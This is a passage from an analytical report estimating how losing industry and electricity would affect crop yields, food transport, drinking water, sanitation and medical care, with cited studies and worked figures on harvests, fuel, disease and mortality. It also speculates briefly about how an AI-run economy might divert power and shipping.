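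By those figures, weeds, animals and disease each take about 11% of the potential harvest even with today's controls, leaving farmers with 67%. Without any control, farmers would harvest 32%, less than half as much as now. If they weeded by hand as effectively as they control weeds today, and only the losses from animals and disease rose, they would harvest 55% of the potential, which is 18% less than they harvest now.

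Hoeing a hectare by hand takes one person several weeks each season and must be done while the crop is young. City people could quickly learn to do it, but they would first need to reach the farms and have enough to eat there. The same workers would also be needed for plowing and planting.

Disease would be harder to control. Farmers now plant large areas with genetically similar crops, so a fungus that can attack one field can attack all of them. Many people would want to plant potatoes because they yield so many calories per hectare, but blight, which farmers now hold back by spraying repeatedly, could destroy the crop.

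### Seed

Wheat, most rice, and soybeans mostly pollinate themselves, so farmers can save part of the harvest and sow it the next year. Most corn is grown from hybrid seed, which companies make by crossing two inbred lines to get plants that grow unusually well. Farmers could save seed from that corn too, but the next crop would be uneven and often yield a fifth to a third less.

Older varieties breed true, but Moersdorf and colleagues warn that there might not be enough seed of these varieties to plant today's cropland. A shortage of corn seed wouldn't last long if farmers protected the seed they had. A hectare takes about 20 kilograms of seed and could yield 2 tonnes even under poor conditions, enough to sow 100 hectares. Wheat multiplies more slowly, because a hectare needs about 150 kilograms of seed. Farmers would have to set aside 7.5% of a 2-tonne harvest to replant the same area.

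Cole and colleagues think farmers might be able to maintain improved varieties indefinitely. That seems optimistic for crops that depend on disease resistance. The economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode found that American farmers before 1940 had to keep adopting new wheat varieties as pests and diseases spread. Yields were flat in that period, and without a good deal of plant breeding they would have fallen.

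### Phosphate and potash

Crops could go longer without phosphate fertilizer than without nitrogen fertilizer, at least on land that has received plenty of phosphate. A wheat harvest of two tonnes per hectare removes about 7 kilograms of phosphorus. If past fertilizing had left 300 kilograms in each hectare of soil and roots could eventually reach a third of it, the reserve would last about 14 harvests. Many African fields have no such reserve, because farmers have been removing phosphorus with their crops for decades without replacing it.

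The models handle phosphorus poorly. Farmers usually spread it together with nitrogen, so Moersdorf and colleagues couldn't separate the two effects and left phosphorus out. Their nitrogen figures therefore include some of phosphorus's effect. Ahvo and colleagues modeled phosphorus separately, but they note that phosphorus already in the soil could reduce the impact of a short interruption in supply, and that their model doesn't capture the decline that would follow a long one.

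Potassium is easier to recycle because most of what a cereal takes up stays in the straw. If oxen eat the straw and farmers spread the manure, little potassium leaves the farm. Root crops and sugar beet remove much more. Cole and colleagues propose burning old wood from landfills and spreading the potassium-rich ash, but wood contains only about 0.1% potassium. Replacing the 41.6 million tonnes of potash that farmers used in 2025 would take roughly 35 billion tonnes of wood, more than ten times what the world cuts in a year. Ash could help vegetable gardens and the poorest fields.

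### Combining the losses

As with the nutrients in fertilizer trials, the losses from removing each input can't be added together. In the regression, wheat can lose up to 45% of its yield without nitrogen and up to 39% without pesticides. Those add up to 84%, but the formula's estimate for losing every input, including machines and water, is 48%. The estimate is lower partly because the average farm never used the maximum of each input, and partly because of how the inputs work together.

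Suppose an irrigated cornfield in Nebraska yields 11 tonnes per hectare. Without the pump, the rain is enough for 6 tonnes. Without fertilizer, the nitrogen in the soil is enough for 5 tonnes. There are three simple ways to estimate the yield without either:

| Method | Yield | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Add the two losses | 0 tonnes | 100% |
| Multiply the shares that remain, as the regression does | 2.7 tonnes | 75% |
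| Let the scarcer input set the yield | 5 tonnes | 55% |

The last method, the law of the minimum, fits water and nutrients best. In line with this, Ahvo and colleagues found that for most crops, cutting all fertilizers reduced yields nearly as much as cutting every input. Multiplying makes more sense for pests, because they take a share of whatever grows.

Losing two inputs that can replace each other could reduce yields by more than the two separate losses combined. A farmer without weedkiller can pull a mechanical hoe behind a tractor, and a farmer without a tractor could, in principle, spray weeds by hand, so either loss alone might reduce yields only slightly. A farmer who lost both would have to hoe every row by hand. Models that remove inputs one at a time would not capture this larger combined loss, and neither would a regression without interactions between inputs.

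### How many people the harvest could feed

The calorie budget used for the nitrogen-only case, with 50 calories of food for every 100 calories of crops, also works here.

| Yield loss | People fed if crops are divided among uses as now | People fed if they get all the feed and fuel crops |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.8 billion | Everyone |
| 40% | 5.0 billion | Everyone |
| 50% | 4.2 billion | Just about everyone |
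| 60% | 3.3 billion | 6.6 billion |
| 70% | 2.5 billion | 5.0 billion |

The first row is close to the regression's estimate for the first year. Losses in later years would probably fall in the next three rows, and the last row covers failures to organize enough labor, tools or animals. Cole and colleagues calculate that even at 60%, the harvest could meet 115% of human needs. They assume that people stop feeding edible crops to animals and halve the food they lose after harvest. Halving those losses would be difficult without powered grain dryers or refrigeration.

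Some regions would also be much shorter of food than the world average suggests. Cole and colleagues estimate that at pre-industrial yields, North America could supply 5,500 calories per person per day, Asia 2,200, Africa 1,800 and Europe 1,300. Africa's yields would fall the least because they are already low, but it would still run short. Europe would have to import food or its population would shrink, and the nearest large surplus would be across the Atlantic.

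## Getting food from farms to people without fuel or electricity

A country can harvest enough grain for everyone and still have people starve in its cities, because much of the grain sits in silos near the fields and most people live elsewhere. Somebody has to dry, store, grind, haul and sell the grain before a city family can cook and eat it, and nearly all of those steps now use electricity or fuel. *Assessing food system vulnerabilities*, a study of how a city's food supply can fail, points out that processors, shops and food banks depend on the same energy, roads and workers. A food bank could therefore run out in the same week as the supermarket.

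Cole and colleagues estimate that in the total-loss case, stored food would feed the world for about four months if people wasted little and ate almost no meat. Grain makes up three months of that supply, and the rest is in homes, shops and warehouses. The estimate assumes that industry fails when grain stocks are at their lowest. *Feeding Everyone if the Sun is Obscured and Industry is Disabled* (Denkenberger, Cole and colleagues, 2017) uses average stocks instead and estimates six months. When Cole and colleagues divided the stocks among continents according to grain production, North America had nearly ten months of food and Africa less than two.

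### From the field to the kitchen

**Drying and storage.** Wheat is often dry enough to store at harvest, but corn usually isn't. Farmers dry it with gas burners and electric fans. Without this equipment, a bin of wet corn can spoil within a week or two in mild weather. Farmers could let the ears dry on the stalk and keep them in narrow slatted cribs, as American farmers did before they had dryers, or spread the grain on a road in the sun. Dry grain keeps for a year or more without power if insects and rats stay out.

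**Milling.** Flour mills stop as soon as the power fails. One person with a good hand mill can grind perhaps 20 kilograms a day, so a city of ten million would need about 300,000 people to grind its grain. Boiling the grain whole would be easier, but it takes more fuel. People eating soybeans meant for animals would have to cook them thoroughly, because raw soybeans interfere with digestion.

About 70% of America's food is refrigerated at some point on its way to the table, according to Modern Farmer's *Is Your Refrigerator Running?* (2014). Without power, a full freezer stays cold for about two days if nobody opens it. Generators help only while their owners can get fuel. *Risk factors threatening the sustainability of crop farming in South Africa* describes growers who used generators during the country's power cuts but couldn't afford to keep running them, and who sometimes had too little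 warning to buy fuel. People could salt meat or dry it over wood fires. Losing refrigeration would harm the quality of diets more than it would cut calories, since grain, beans, sugar and oil don't need to be kept cold.

**Trucks, trains and ships.** A long-distance truck with full tanks can run for several days, but refilling it is harder. The best account of what fails, and when, is a 2011 study for the German government by Thomas Petermann and colleagues, which Florian Jehn summarizes in English in *The consequences of large scale blackouts*. Filling stations can't pump, so car traffic drops sharply after the first 24 hours. Electric trains stop within minutes and block the track for diesel ones. Ports largely close because their loading equipment has no power. People could lift fuel out of a station's tank with a hand pump, but the refineries, pipelines and fuel depots that resupply the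 station also need electricity, as PNNL, a US government laboratory, stresses.

Without electricity, card payments and cash machines fail almost at once, and according to Jehn's summary, most bank branches close within a few days. Shops could accept handwritten credit or printed ration cards. Food can also be held up after it arrives. *Replacing humans with machines is leaving truckloads of food stranded and unusable* (Durham University, 2026) describes British deliveries that nobody can use because an automated system has failed to approve them.

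Electric stoves would stop working immediately, and piped gas would last only until the network lost pressure. A household's gas bottle might last a few weeks. After that, people would burn wood. Families who cook over open fires commonly use about a kilogram per person per day, so a city of ten million would need about 10,000 tonnes of wood a day, more than the weight of its food. Communal kitchens with large covered pots might need less than half as much.

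### The blackout model and its test in Venezuela

Most of these failures make others worse. A blackout stops the pumps that move fuel and shuts down the phone networks that grid operators use to restart power stations. Without fuel, trucks can't deliver spare parts, and workers who can't travel or get food don't come in to make repairs. A shortage of workers could also start these failures. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) describes a pandemic that keeps grid staff at home until small blackouts accumulate, power stations shut down automatically, and too few people remain to restart them.

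*Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* (Blouin, Herwix and colleagues, 2024) models five linked systems on which the food supply depends: the electric grid, liquid fuels, the internet, transportation and the workforce. The paper applies the model to a cyberattack on the US grid and to a nuclear explosion high above the country, whose electromagnetic pulse damages the grid and electronics across most of the continental United States.

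They tested the model on Venezuela, where a nationwide blackout began on March 7, 2019, and lasted about a week in much of the country. According to Jehn, the model accurately reproduced the observed effects. Pulse Kenya's *Race against time in blackout-hit Venezuela to save food stocks* describes a man selling small bags of ice from a truck for three dollars each and a woman cutting the price of her papayas before they rotted.

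The test was useful but narrow. A week without power shows little about a year without it, because households still have food in the cupboard and trucks still have diesel in their tanks. Venezuela also had shortages before the test began. Amnesty International's *Punished Zulia* (2019) describes a border state whose people had struggled for years to get food and fuel, and who spent 18 to 20 hours a day without electricity until that April. The head of the national dairy and livestock association told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) that the country's farms met only about 20% of its food needs. The test therefore shows more about imported food in a country used to shortages than about moving a large harvest out of the American Midwest.

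For the United States, the outcome depended on how long repairs took. If the grid recovered from a cyberattack within a few weeks or months, people would eat substantially less, but Blouin and colleagues thought there would probably be enough calories for everyone if people shared food equitably. If recovery from the electromagnetic pulse took a year, there could be famine. Jehn reports that in the team's more pessimistic version, the available food fell below half its previous level. If that means half of what Americans actually eat, it is little more than 1,000 calories a day, which few people could live on for many months.

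This is a grim result for a country that grows far more grain than its people eat, and it assumes that the grid loses only 60% of its capacity and is then repaired. In the total-loss case, there is no grid power and there are no repairs. Jehn expects a complete loss to look like the pessimistic version or worse. He adds that the model treats the country as a single unit, although some districts would barely suffer while others went hungry. Petermann and colleagues thought predictions beyond the first week were mostly impossible, so the figures for later months deserve much less trust than those for the first days.

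Automation would probably make a long blackout deadlier. *What Happens When the Machines Stop?* (Herwix, Tieman and colleagues, 2023) simulated extreme blackouts and found that more digitalized food systems coped significantly worse. An AI-run economy might have few paper records or warehouse workers to fall back on.

### Food for a city of ten million

A person can live for a while on about 600 grams of grain a day, which supplies roughly 2,000 calories. Ten million people would need 6,000 tonnes a day. An ordinary diet weighs two or three times as much, mostly because fruit, vegetables and milk contain so much water.

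How far the grain must travel depends on crop yields. The city eats 2.2 million tonnes of grain a year. If each hectare produced one tonne more than the farmers needed for food and seed, the city would need 22,000 square kilometers of cropland. If a third of the surrounding land were cropland, it would all lie within about 145 kilometers of the city, and the average tonne would travel roughly 100 kilometers.

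Denkenberger and colleagues propose using oxen to pull cars with their engines removed, which would leave room for about 800 kilograms of cargo. One ox could pull such a car at walking pace for six hours a day, including on hills. The other loads and speeds below are typical.

| Transport over 100 km | Load | Round trip | Needed to deliver 6,000 tonnes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks | 25 tonnes | 1 day | 240 trucks and 37,000 liters of diesel a day |
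| Horse-drawn canal boats | 25 tonnes | 8 days | 1,900 boats and horses |
| Cars without engines, pulled by oxen | 0.8 tonnes | 10 days | 75,000 cars and oxen |
| Porters | 30 kg, of which they eat 8 | 8 days | 2.2 million people |

Boats are by far the best substitute for trucks, but most cities have no canal connecting them to the farms that grow their grain. A modern river barge holds about 1,500 tonnes, so four a day would carry enough grain, and on some rivers they could drift downstream. Animals would struggle to pull such heavy barges back upstream.

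Porters could feed a town from nearby villages, but not from far away, because they eat the food they carry. Suppose a porter sets out with 30 kilograms of food, eats a kilogram a day and walks 25 kilometers a day. The porter could deliver nothing to a city 375 kilometers away, because the 15-day walk there would use half the food and the walk home would use the rest.

Oxen have the same problem unless they can graze or find hay along the road. Denkenberger and colleagues calculate that the world's cattle could move far more food overland than people would need to move, even with hauls totaling 4,000 kilometers. But an ox would take three months to walk 2,000 kilometers and eat about a tonne of fodder on the way, which is more than the car it pulls can carry.

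The trucks need only 37,000 liters of diesel a day, less than a teaspoon per person. Based on the figures Moersdorf and colleagues used, about 36 million tonnes of the world's stored diesel would remain after a year of farming. That is enough to carry everyone's grain 100 kilometers for more than three years, or 400 kilometers for almost one. Feeding cities during that time would depend largely on whether governments could take control of the storage tanks, get the fuel out and keep it for food trucks.

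### Moving people to the food

If people moved out of cities, grain would not have to be hauled there every day. In *Non Food Needs if Industry is Disabled*, Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues (2016) propose such a relocation for a world without electricity, using ships refitted with sails to cross oceans. They conclude that the relocation is possible even in the worst case, and that nearly everyone's needs other than food could be met in the short and medium term.

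A healthy adult could walk 100 kilometers in four or five days, but small children, the sick and many old people could not. Trucking them to the food would take less fuel than bringing them grain only if the shortage lasted more than about 200 days, because a person with luggage and supplies weighs about 120 kilograms, as much as 200 days' grain.

Cole and colleagues would move 280 million people out of Europe and 160 million out of Africa, sending 400 million to North America and 40 million to Oceania. They assume a typical voyage of 12,000 kilometers, and the ships would bring grain back to people still waiting to leave. They think that with other food sources, such as fish and newly cleared land, probably nobody would have to change continents.

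The fleet could easily carry the weight, but space and time are tighter limits. Denkenberger and colleagues put the capacity of the world's cargo ships at 800 million tonnes and cite Abdelkhaliq's work for an estimate that sails would move them at half their present speed. That capacity equals 16,000 ships of 50,000 tonnes each. If each ship took 5,000 passengers and needed 38 days per crossing, moving 440 million people would take about 14 months. Africa's stored food would run out in two months, so the first grain shipments would matter more to most Africans than passage on a ship.

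Half speed may be optimistic as well. The *Preussen*, one of the largest sailing cargo ships ever built, carried about 8,000 tonnes under 6,800 square meters of sail. A 50,000-tonne ship would need roughly three times that sail area, and masts to hold it. The European Maritime Safety Agency's *Update on Potential of Wind-Assisted Propulsion for Shipping* notes that container ships have less free deck space for such equipment than bulk carriers and tankers, and that sails can get in the way of bridges and cranes. Towing kites take up less room. The most common system today, according to the Swedish research institute RISE, is the rotor sail, a tall cylinder that a motor has to spin.

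Purpose-built sailing ships would be too small to replace the fleet. Low-tech Magazine (2021) describes the EcoClipper500, a design that would carry 500 tonnes. Matching one ordinary bulk carrier would take a hundred of these ships, each with nearly as large a crew as the bulk carrier.

The plan also assumes a great deal of cooperation. North America would have to admit more people than now live in the United States, shipowners would have to give up their ships, and farmers would have to share their grain with strangers. Cole and colleagues explicitly leave out economics and politics. In an AI-run economy, the ships might still work but be carrying something else.

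In 2021, Denkenberger and colleagues called for governments to have response plans ready, and for a worldwide network of shortwave radios with backup power to tell people that a plan exists and where to go. City dwellers would move to the countryside early enough to help with the harvest. Without such preparation, they expect people in cities to run short of food and water, leave in large numbers and split into ever smaller groups. Many of these proposals were untested, and they guessed that only some thousands of people knew of them.

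## Drinking water and sewage treatment without power and chemicals

A city without power would run out of tap water before it ran out of food. Tanks and generators could keep most taps running for a few days, but few waterworks could last much more than a week without fuel deliveries. After that, people would drink whatever water they could find. Thirst would kill some of them, mainly in desert cities, but most cities stand near a river or lake, so diarrhea from polluted water would be the bigger danger.

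### How a water system fails

The pumps that deliver tap water also keep dirt out of cracked pipes by keeping the mains under pressure. The US Environmental Protection Agency (2023) warns that contaminants can enter from the surrounding soil and groundwater when pressure drops, so the water may be unsafe even if the plant treated it properly.

Between 2011 and 2014, the US Department of Homeland Security surveyed 134 water treatment plants, and every one needed electricity and chemicals. According to the department's *Sector Resilience Report* (2014), 87% had backup power, typically enough to run at least two-thirds of their operations for seven days without refueling. Storage tanks between the plant and its customers typically hold two to five days' supply. Operators volunteered for the survey, so their plants may be better prepared than most. They may also have underestimated what their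 plants need, since only 20% reported depending on road transport, although trucks usually bring both the chemicals and the generator fuel.

Richmond, Virginia, lost its water much faster. A winter storm cut the power to its treatment plant at about 5:50 a.m. on January 6, 2025, and a switch that should have connected a second power line failed. The outage lasted about 80 minutes, according to City of Richmond (2025). Axios' *Timeline* (2025) reports that a backup battery lasted 45 minutes and the plant's control system then crashed. Valves stayed open and water flooded the basement, damaging electrical equipment. By 2 p.m. there were reports of dry taps. Most residents had no more than a trickle until January 9, and they had to boil their water until January 11 (Axios, 2025).

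The Virginia Department of Health called the crisis "completely avoidable". To save money, the plant had been using only one of its two power lines in winter. The batteries that should have closed the valves were too old, and somebody had to start the diesel generators by hand. Probably few plants have all these faults. But Richmond had grid power again within four hours, along with replacement pumps and electricians from a neighboring county. In the total-loss case, a flooded pump might never run again.

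Sewage systems need pumps too. Sewers slope downhill, and where they get too deep, a pump lifts the sewage so that it can flow down the next stretch. When the pumps stop, sewage backs up into homes or runs untreated into rivers, from which the next city may draw its water. Dry taps reduce the flow because people can't flush, so the overflow is worst when the waterworks still has fuel and the sewage system doesn't.

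### Chlorine and diesel

Even when there is plenty of chlorine, some of the waterworks that need it most may be unable to get it, the same difficulty as with animal feed. Water treatment takes only 5% of the chlorine that Americans use, while 77% goes to making organic chemicals, according to CISA (2022), the US infrastructure security agency, so it should be easy to redirect enough to keep water safe. But in 2021, when storms and other breakdowns shut about 15% of US capacity, several water systems had to ask the EPA to help them find chlorine, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Q & A on USEPA's Proposal to Ban Asbestos Diaphragm Use*, which was written to oppose a regulation.

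In the gradual case, a chlorine plant that sells only a twentieth of its output to waterworks would probably close if its other customers stopped buying. Chlorine plants also need water, and they need parts that only a few firms make. Three associations of water suppliers, AWWA, AMWA and NRWA (2022), pointed out that a proposed ban on one such part, the asbestos diaphragm, would affect nearly 30% of US chlorine production.

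Disinfection takes very little chlorine. Jersey City became the first American city to chlorinate its supply in 1908, and waterworks of that period used 8 to 16 pounds of bleaching powder per million gallons (1 to 2 grams per cubic meter), according to *Public Health Efforts and the Decline in Urban Mortality* (2018). Relief agencies commonly aim for at least 15 liters of water per person per day. To treat 15 liters per person at those doses, a city of ten million would need at most 300 kilograms of powder a day, less than half of what one ox could pull in a car without an engine. Dirty water would need a larger dose.

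Moving the water is much harder. Fifteen liters a day for each of ten million people weighs 150,000 tonnes, 25 times as much as their grain. Pumping and treating a cubic meter typically takes about half a kilowatt-hour, so supplying 50 liters per person would take 250,000 kilowatt-hours a day. Diesel generators could produce that from about 71,000 liters of fuel, roughly twice what the city's grain trucks would need. Supplying that much water to everyone in the world who has piped water would use about 11 million tonnes of diesel a year, nearly a third of the 36 million tonnes that might remain after a year of farming. Leaks would raise the figure. Running the pumps for only a few hours a day would save fuel but let dirt into the pipes whenever the pressure dropped.

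High electricity prices alone probably wouldn't cut off people's water. In the earlier example of an AI-run economy that bids power up to $1,400 per megawatt-hour, pumping and treating 50 liters a day for one person would cost 3.5 cents. Even a very poor family could probably pay that. The family would be more likely to lose its water because the company that made the pumps or chemicals had closed.

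### How many people rely on pumped water

WHO and UNICEF estimate that about 5 billion people, a little under two-thirds of the world's population, have piped water. Nobody seems to count how many of them depend on pumps. Some systems, including New York's, run mostly by gravity, though tall buildings there need pumps to reach the upper floors. The table uses a guess that a fifth of people with piped water would keep some flow by gravity.

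| Main source of drinking water | People | What happens without power |
|---|---|---|
| Pipes that need pumps | About 4 billion | Taps run dry within hours to about a week |
| Pipes fed by gravity | About 1 billion | Water still flows, but without treatment once chemicals run out |
| Wells, springs, rainwater, trucks and bottles | About 3.2 billion | Open wells and hand pumps still work; motor pumps and deliveries stop |
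| Rivers, lakes and ponds | About 0.1 billion | Little changes at first |

The people in the last two rows would also be affected, because city dwellers looking for water would crowd around village wells and untreated sewage would flow past people who drink from rivers. People in desert cities would have the least time. Riyadh gets much of its water from desalination plants on the Gulf coast, about 400 kilometers away, and no other source within walking distance could supply millions of people.

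### What clean water does for death rates

American cities began filtering and chlorinating their water at different times in the early twentieth century, which lets economists compare death rates before and after. Cutler and Miller's *The role of public health improvements in health advances* (2005) used data from 13 cities from 1900 to 1936. It adjusted for changes that affected every city in a given year, differences between the cities' populations, and each city's long-term trend. Clean water lowered the overall death rate by an estimated 12% and the infant death rate by 37% (falls of 0.13 and 0.46 in the natural logarithm of each rate).

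Total mortality in these cities fell by 30% over the period. Cutler and Miller first divided 0.13 by 0.30 and credited clean water with 43% of the decline. But a change in a logarithm is not quite a percentage. In an *Erratum*, they corrected the calculation:

(1 − e^(−0.13)) / 0.30 = 41%

The same correction reduced clean water's share of the decline in infant mortality from 74% to 59%.

Anderson, Charles and Rees (2022), in *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts*, found much smaller effects. They checked the 410 infant death counts against the original data and found copying errors in 79. Cutler and Miller had also taken death rates for the years up to 1917 from yearly government reports, whose population estimates were sometimes far off. For Detroit in 1917, those reports imply slightly over 600,000 people, while a straight line between the 1910 and 1920 censuses gives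 over 800,000. The death rate is 1,894 per 100,000 with the first figure and 1,405 with the second.

| Estimated effect of filtering a city's water | Infant deaths | All deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Cutler and Miller, 13 cities | 35% fewer | 15% fewer |
| Same 13 cities, corrected by Anderson and colleagues | 12% fewer | 8% fewer |
| Anderson and colleagues, 25 cities | 11–12% fewer | 1–3% fewer, possibly no effect |

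Filtration cut typhoid deaths by nearly 40% in the 25 cities, but chlorination had no visible effect on mortality. In a comment also titled *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts*, Cutler and Miller (2022) accepted that the effect on infants was smaller than they had thought, but still credited filtration with 38% of the decline in total mortality. They attributed much of the remaining disagreement to the population figures and to how each team treated years when a filter plant was only partly in use.

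An estimate should use the smaller effects, because Anderson and colleagues calculated population the same way in every year and covered nearly twice as many cities. The larger effect on total mortality is also not robust. In their 2019 reply, Anderson and colleagues showed that it fell by more than half when they left out the separate trend for each city, and an analysis that Cutler had co-written put it at only 4%.

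Even so, these studies measure the effect of losing water treatment, not of losing the water supply itself. Residents of American cities in 1900 had running water before it was filtered, and many had sewers. Marcella Alsan and Claudia Goldin found that in Massachusetts, clean water and sewers together accounted for nearly half of the fall in infant mortality between 1880 and 1920, so losing both could do more harm than losing filters alone. Anderson and colleagues caution that their results apply only to the cities they studied.

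In 1900, about 19 of every 1,000 people died in the cities Cutler and Miller studied. If untreated water added 1 to 3% of that rate to deaths among the 5 billion people who now use piped water, 1 to 3 million more people would die each year. The 12% effect that Cutler and Miller found for filtration and chlorination together would mean about 12 million more deaths a year. Either toll would be terrible, but much smaller than that of a famine that killed a tenth of the world's people.

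### Iraq, Yemen and Sudan

Iraq lost most of its electricity in early 1991, when American and allied aircraft bombed its power stations. Water and sewage pumps stopped, and trade sanctions kept out many of the parts needed to repair them. Later that year, interviewers visited 271 clusters of 25 to 30 households and asked about children who had died. *Effect of the Gulf War on infant and child mortality in Iraq* (Ascherio et al., 1992) reported that children under five had died at about three times the prewar rate. An estimated 46,900 additional children died in eight months (repeated in newspapers such as Green Left, 1992), or roughly 1.5% of the country's young children.

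Water was probably responsible for only part of this. Mortality rose about fivefold in the north and by 70% in Baghdad, although people in Baghdad depended more on pumped water. The army had crushed uprisings in the north and south, and over a million Kurds fled, many into the mountains. *Acute malnutrition and high childhood mortality related to diarrhea*, a study of those refugees, attributes most deaths to diarrhea, dehydration and the malnutrition that followed. The refugees had been healthy before they fled, and relief came quickly. Moving city people to rural camps without latrines can therefore kill more of them than leaving them in a city without running water.

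Later Iraqi figures are less trustworthy. *Morbidity and Mortality among Iraqi Children from 1990 to 1998* (1999) found no agreement about how much child mortality had risen or why. A government survey done with UNICEF later that year showed child mortality more than doubling during the 1990s. In 2017, the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded that Saddam Hussein's government had manipulated that survey, because several surveys after his fall showed no large and lasting rise. A short surge in 1991 could still have happened. The figure of 46,900 is plausible for the combined effect of bombing, sanctions, uprisings and dirty water, but it can't be attributed to water alone.

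Yemen had a huge cholera epidemic during its civil war, when waterworks and sewage plants lacked fuel and parts and many sanitation workers went unpaid. By the end of 2017, health workers had counted about a million suspected cases and 2,200 deaths, or roughly 1 death per 450 cases. The recorded death rate was surprisingly low, but many of the suspected cases may have been ordinary diarrhea, and aid agencies ran hundreds of treatment centers where patients got clean water with salts and sugar, or a drip. Without treatment, severe cholera can kill half its victims.

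A much larger share of reported cholera cases ended in death in Sudan. In May 2025, drone strikes on power stations cut electricity to waterworks around Khartoum, where cholera was already spreading, and people took water straight from the Nile. Sudan's health ministry reported about 2,700 cases and 172 deaths in one week, or 1 death per 16 cases. The count probably missed many mild cases, which would make the death rate look higher, but two years of war had also closed most of Khartoum's hospitals. In the total-loss case, people would have neither Yemen's treatment centers nor the supplies that kept them running.

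### Treating water without industry

**Boiling** kills the germs that cause cholera, typhoid and dysentery, but it takes a lot of wood. Heating a liter of water from 20 to 100 °C takes 335 kilojoules. An open fire puts only about 15% of the wood's energy into the pot, so each liter needs about 140 grams of wood. Boiling three liters of drinking water a day would add over 400 grams to the roughly one kilogram of wood each person already burns for cooking. For a city of ten million, that is another 4,200 tonnes of wood a day. Keeping the water at 65 °C for several minutes would kill most germs and use over 40% less wood than boiling, but people would need some way to measure the temperature.

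**Solar disinfection** needs no fuel. People fill clear plastic bottles with water and leave them in full sun for six hours or under cloud for two days. The water must be fairly clear, and the method works poorly in a northern winter. People also have to treat their water every day. In a randomized trial in rural Bolivia, only about a third of households used the method as instructed, and researchers found no clear reduction in children's diarrhea.

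**Household bleach** is quicker. Two drops of ordinary unscented bleach disinfect a liter of clear water in half an hour, so a one-liter bottle could treat a month's drinking water for about 100 people. Bleach weakens within months, though, and the label may not give the dose, so handing out printed instructions could save lives.

**Slow sand filters** can supply whole neighborhoods. Water sinks through about a meter of sand over gravel, and a film of microbes on the surface removes most of the germs. Each square meter can clean about 2.4 cubic meters a day, so six hectares of filters would supply 15 liters a day to ten million people. Builders need clean sand, pipes and a site where water can flow in by gravity. The film takes several weeks to form, and people would have to boil or chlorinate their water until then.

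**Latrines** keep sewage out of the water. Relief agencies commonly aim for at least one per 20 people, or 500,000 for the city. People have to dig them away from wells and above the groundwater. A village can do this in a few days with shovels, but residents of apartment towers may have nowhere to dig. They could use buckets with ash or sawdust if somebody collected and buried the contents.

None of this requires advanced technology, so Abdelkhaliq and colleagues' conclusion that nearly everyone could have water and sanitation without industry is physically plausible. But people would need to get instructions and materials within days and have enough food to do the work. Some places could also keep a few pumps running. ALLFED, a research group that plans for global food disasters, has studied generating electricity with car engines that run on gas from heated wood.

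Cold would destroy some water systems that people might otherwise restart. ALLFED's researchers estimated in 2025 that deep frost in a nuclear winter could freeze up to 9 million kilometers of city water pipes and cut off the supply to more than 2 billion people. An ordinary winter wouldn't freeze the ground that deeply, but standing water in the pipes of an unheated building can freeze and burst them overnight. Residents could prevent that if they were told to drain the pipes as soon as the power failed.

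## Medicine, hospitals and heating without industrial supply

Losing medicine would kill far fewer people than losing food, but some would die within hours. Roughly 13 or 14 million people, about one in 600, need intensive care, dialysis or insulin to stay alive. Most of them would die within weeks of their supplies running out. Many more people take drugs for HIV or high blood pressure, or will one day need an antibiotic or a cesarean. Deaths among them would accumulate over years.

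### The patients who would die first

A patient on a ventilator can die within minutes if the machine stops and nobody pumps air in by hand. Hospitals have backup generators, typically with fuel for two to four days. They also need oxygen, which is separated from air in plants that run on electricity, and a large hospital's tank may last a week or two. Judging from national bed counts, about half a million people are probably in intensive care at any time, though there is no good worldwide count.

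Dialysis machines clean the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, usually in three sessions a week, and each session uses about 120 liters of purified water. Patients who stop treatment typically die in one or two weeks, though those whose kidneys still work a little last longer. *Choice of the Dialysis Modality*, a 2023 review, puts the number of people living on dialysis or with a transplanted kidney at 2.5 to 3 million. That is close to estimates for 2010, and treatment has spread since, so 3 to 4 million on dialysis alone is a better guess for today.

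Type 1 diabetes accounts for most of the 13 or 14 million. *Magnesium and Diabetes* cites the International Diabetes Federation's estimate for 2025 of 9.5 million people with the disease. Their bodies make almost no insulin, and without manufactured insulin their blood turns acidic, which usually kills them within days or weeks. Before insulin became available in 1922, doctors kept some children alive for a year or more on a near-starvation diet.

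| Treatment | People who need it now | When most would die without it |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | About 0.5 million | Hours to days |
| Dialysis | 3–4 million | One to a few weeks |
| Insulin for type 1 diabetes | 9.5 million | Days to weeks after the last dose |

Rationing could delay many of the diabetes deaths. Most of the world's insulin goes to people with type 2 diabetes, who usually still make some of their own. If people with type 1 use a fifth of the total, a three-month stock reserved for them would last 15 months. Some people with type 2 would die as a result. The stock would also need refrigeration.

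The total omits people who use oxygen or breathing machines at home, because many of them could survive without the equipment, though in worse health. This group is large. In New York, 7.6% of households include someone who uses electric medical equipment, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*.

Rich countries would lose a larger share of their people this way, because countries without dialysis clinics have few dialysis patients. One European in 910 is on dialysis or has a transplanted kidney, according to *The ERA Registry Annual Report 2023*, and in Portugal it is one in 490. Less than a third of the world's people have access to such treatment. *Allo-Hemodialysis*, a 2026 review, cites an estimate that 2.2 to 7.1 million people died in 2010 because they couldn't get it.

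### Deaths that would build up over years

About 31 million people take HIV drugs. If they stop, the virus rebounds within weeks, but their immune systems usually take months or years to fail. If a tenth of them then died each year, that would be about 3 million deaths a year at first. People with transplanted organs would have less time, because most would reject the organ within months without anti-rejection drugs.

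Roughly 600 million people take medicine for high blood pressure. In trials, lowering blood pressure by 10 points cut deaths by about 13%. If 2% of these people now die each year, stopping the drugs would add nearly 2 million deaths a year, mostly from strokes and heart attacks.

Childbirth would become much more dangerous. About 260,000 women a year now die from pregnancy or birth. Without modern medicine, about 1 in 100 births killed the mother. At that rate, today's 130 million births a year would result in about 1.3 million deaths. Births would fall in a famine, though, and trained midwives can prevent some deaths with clean hands and simple tools.

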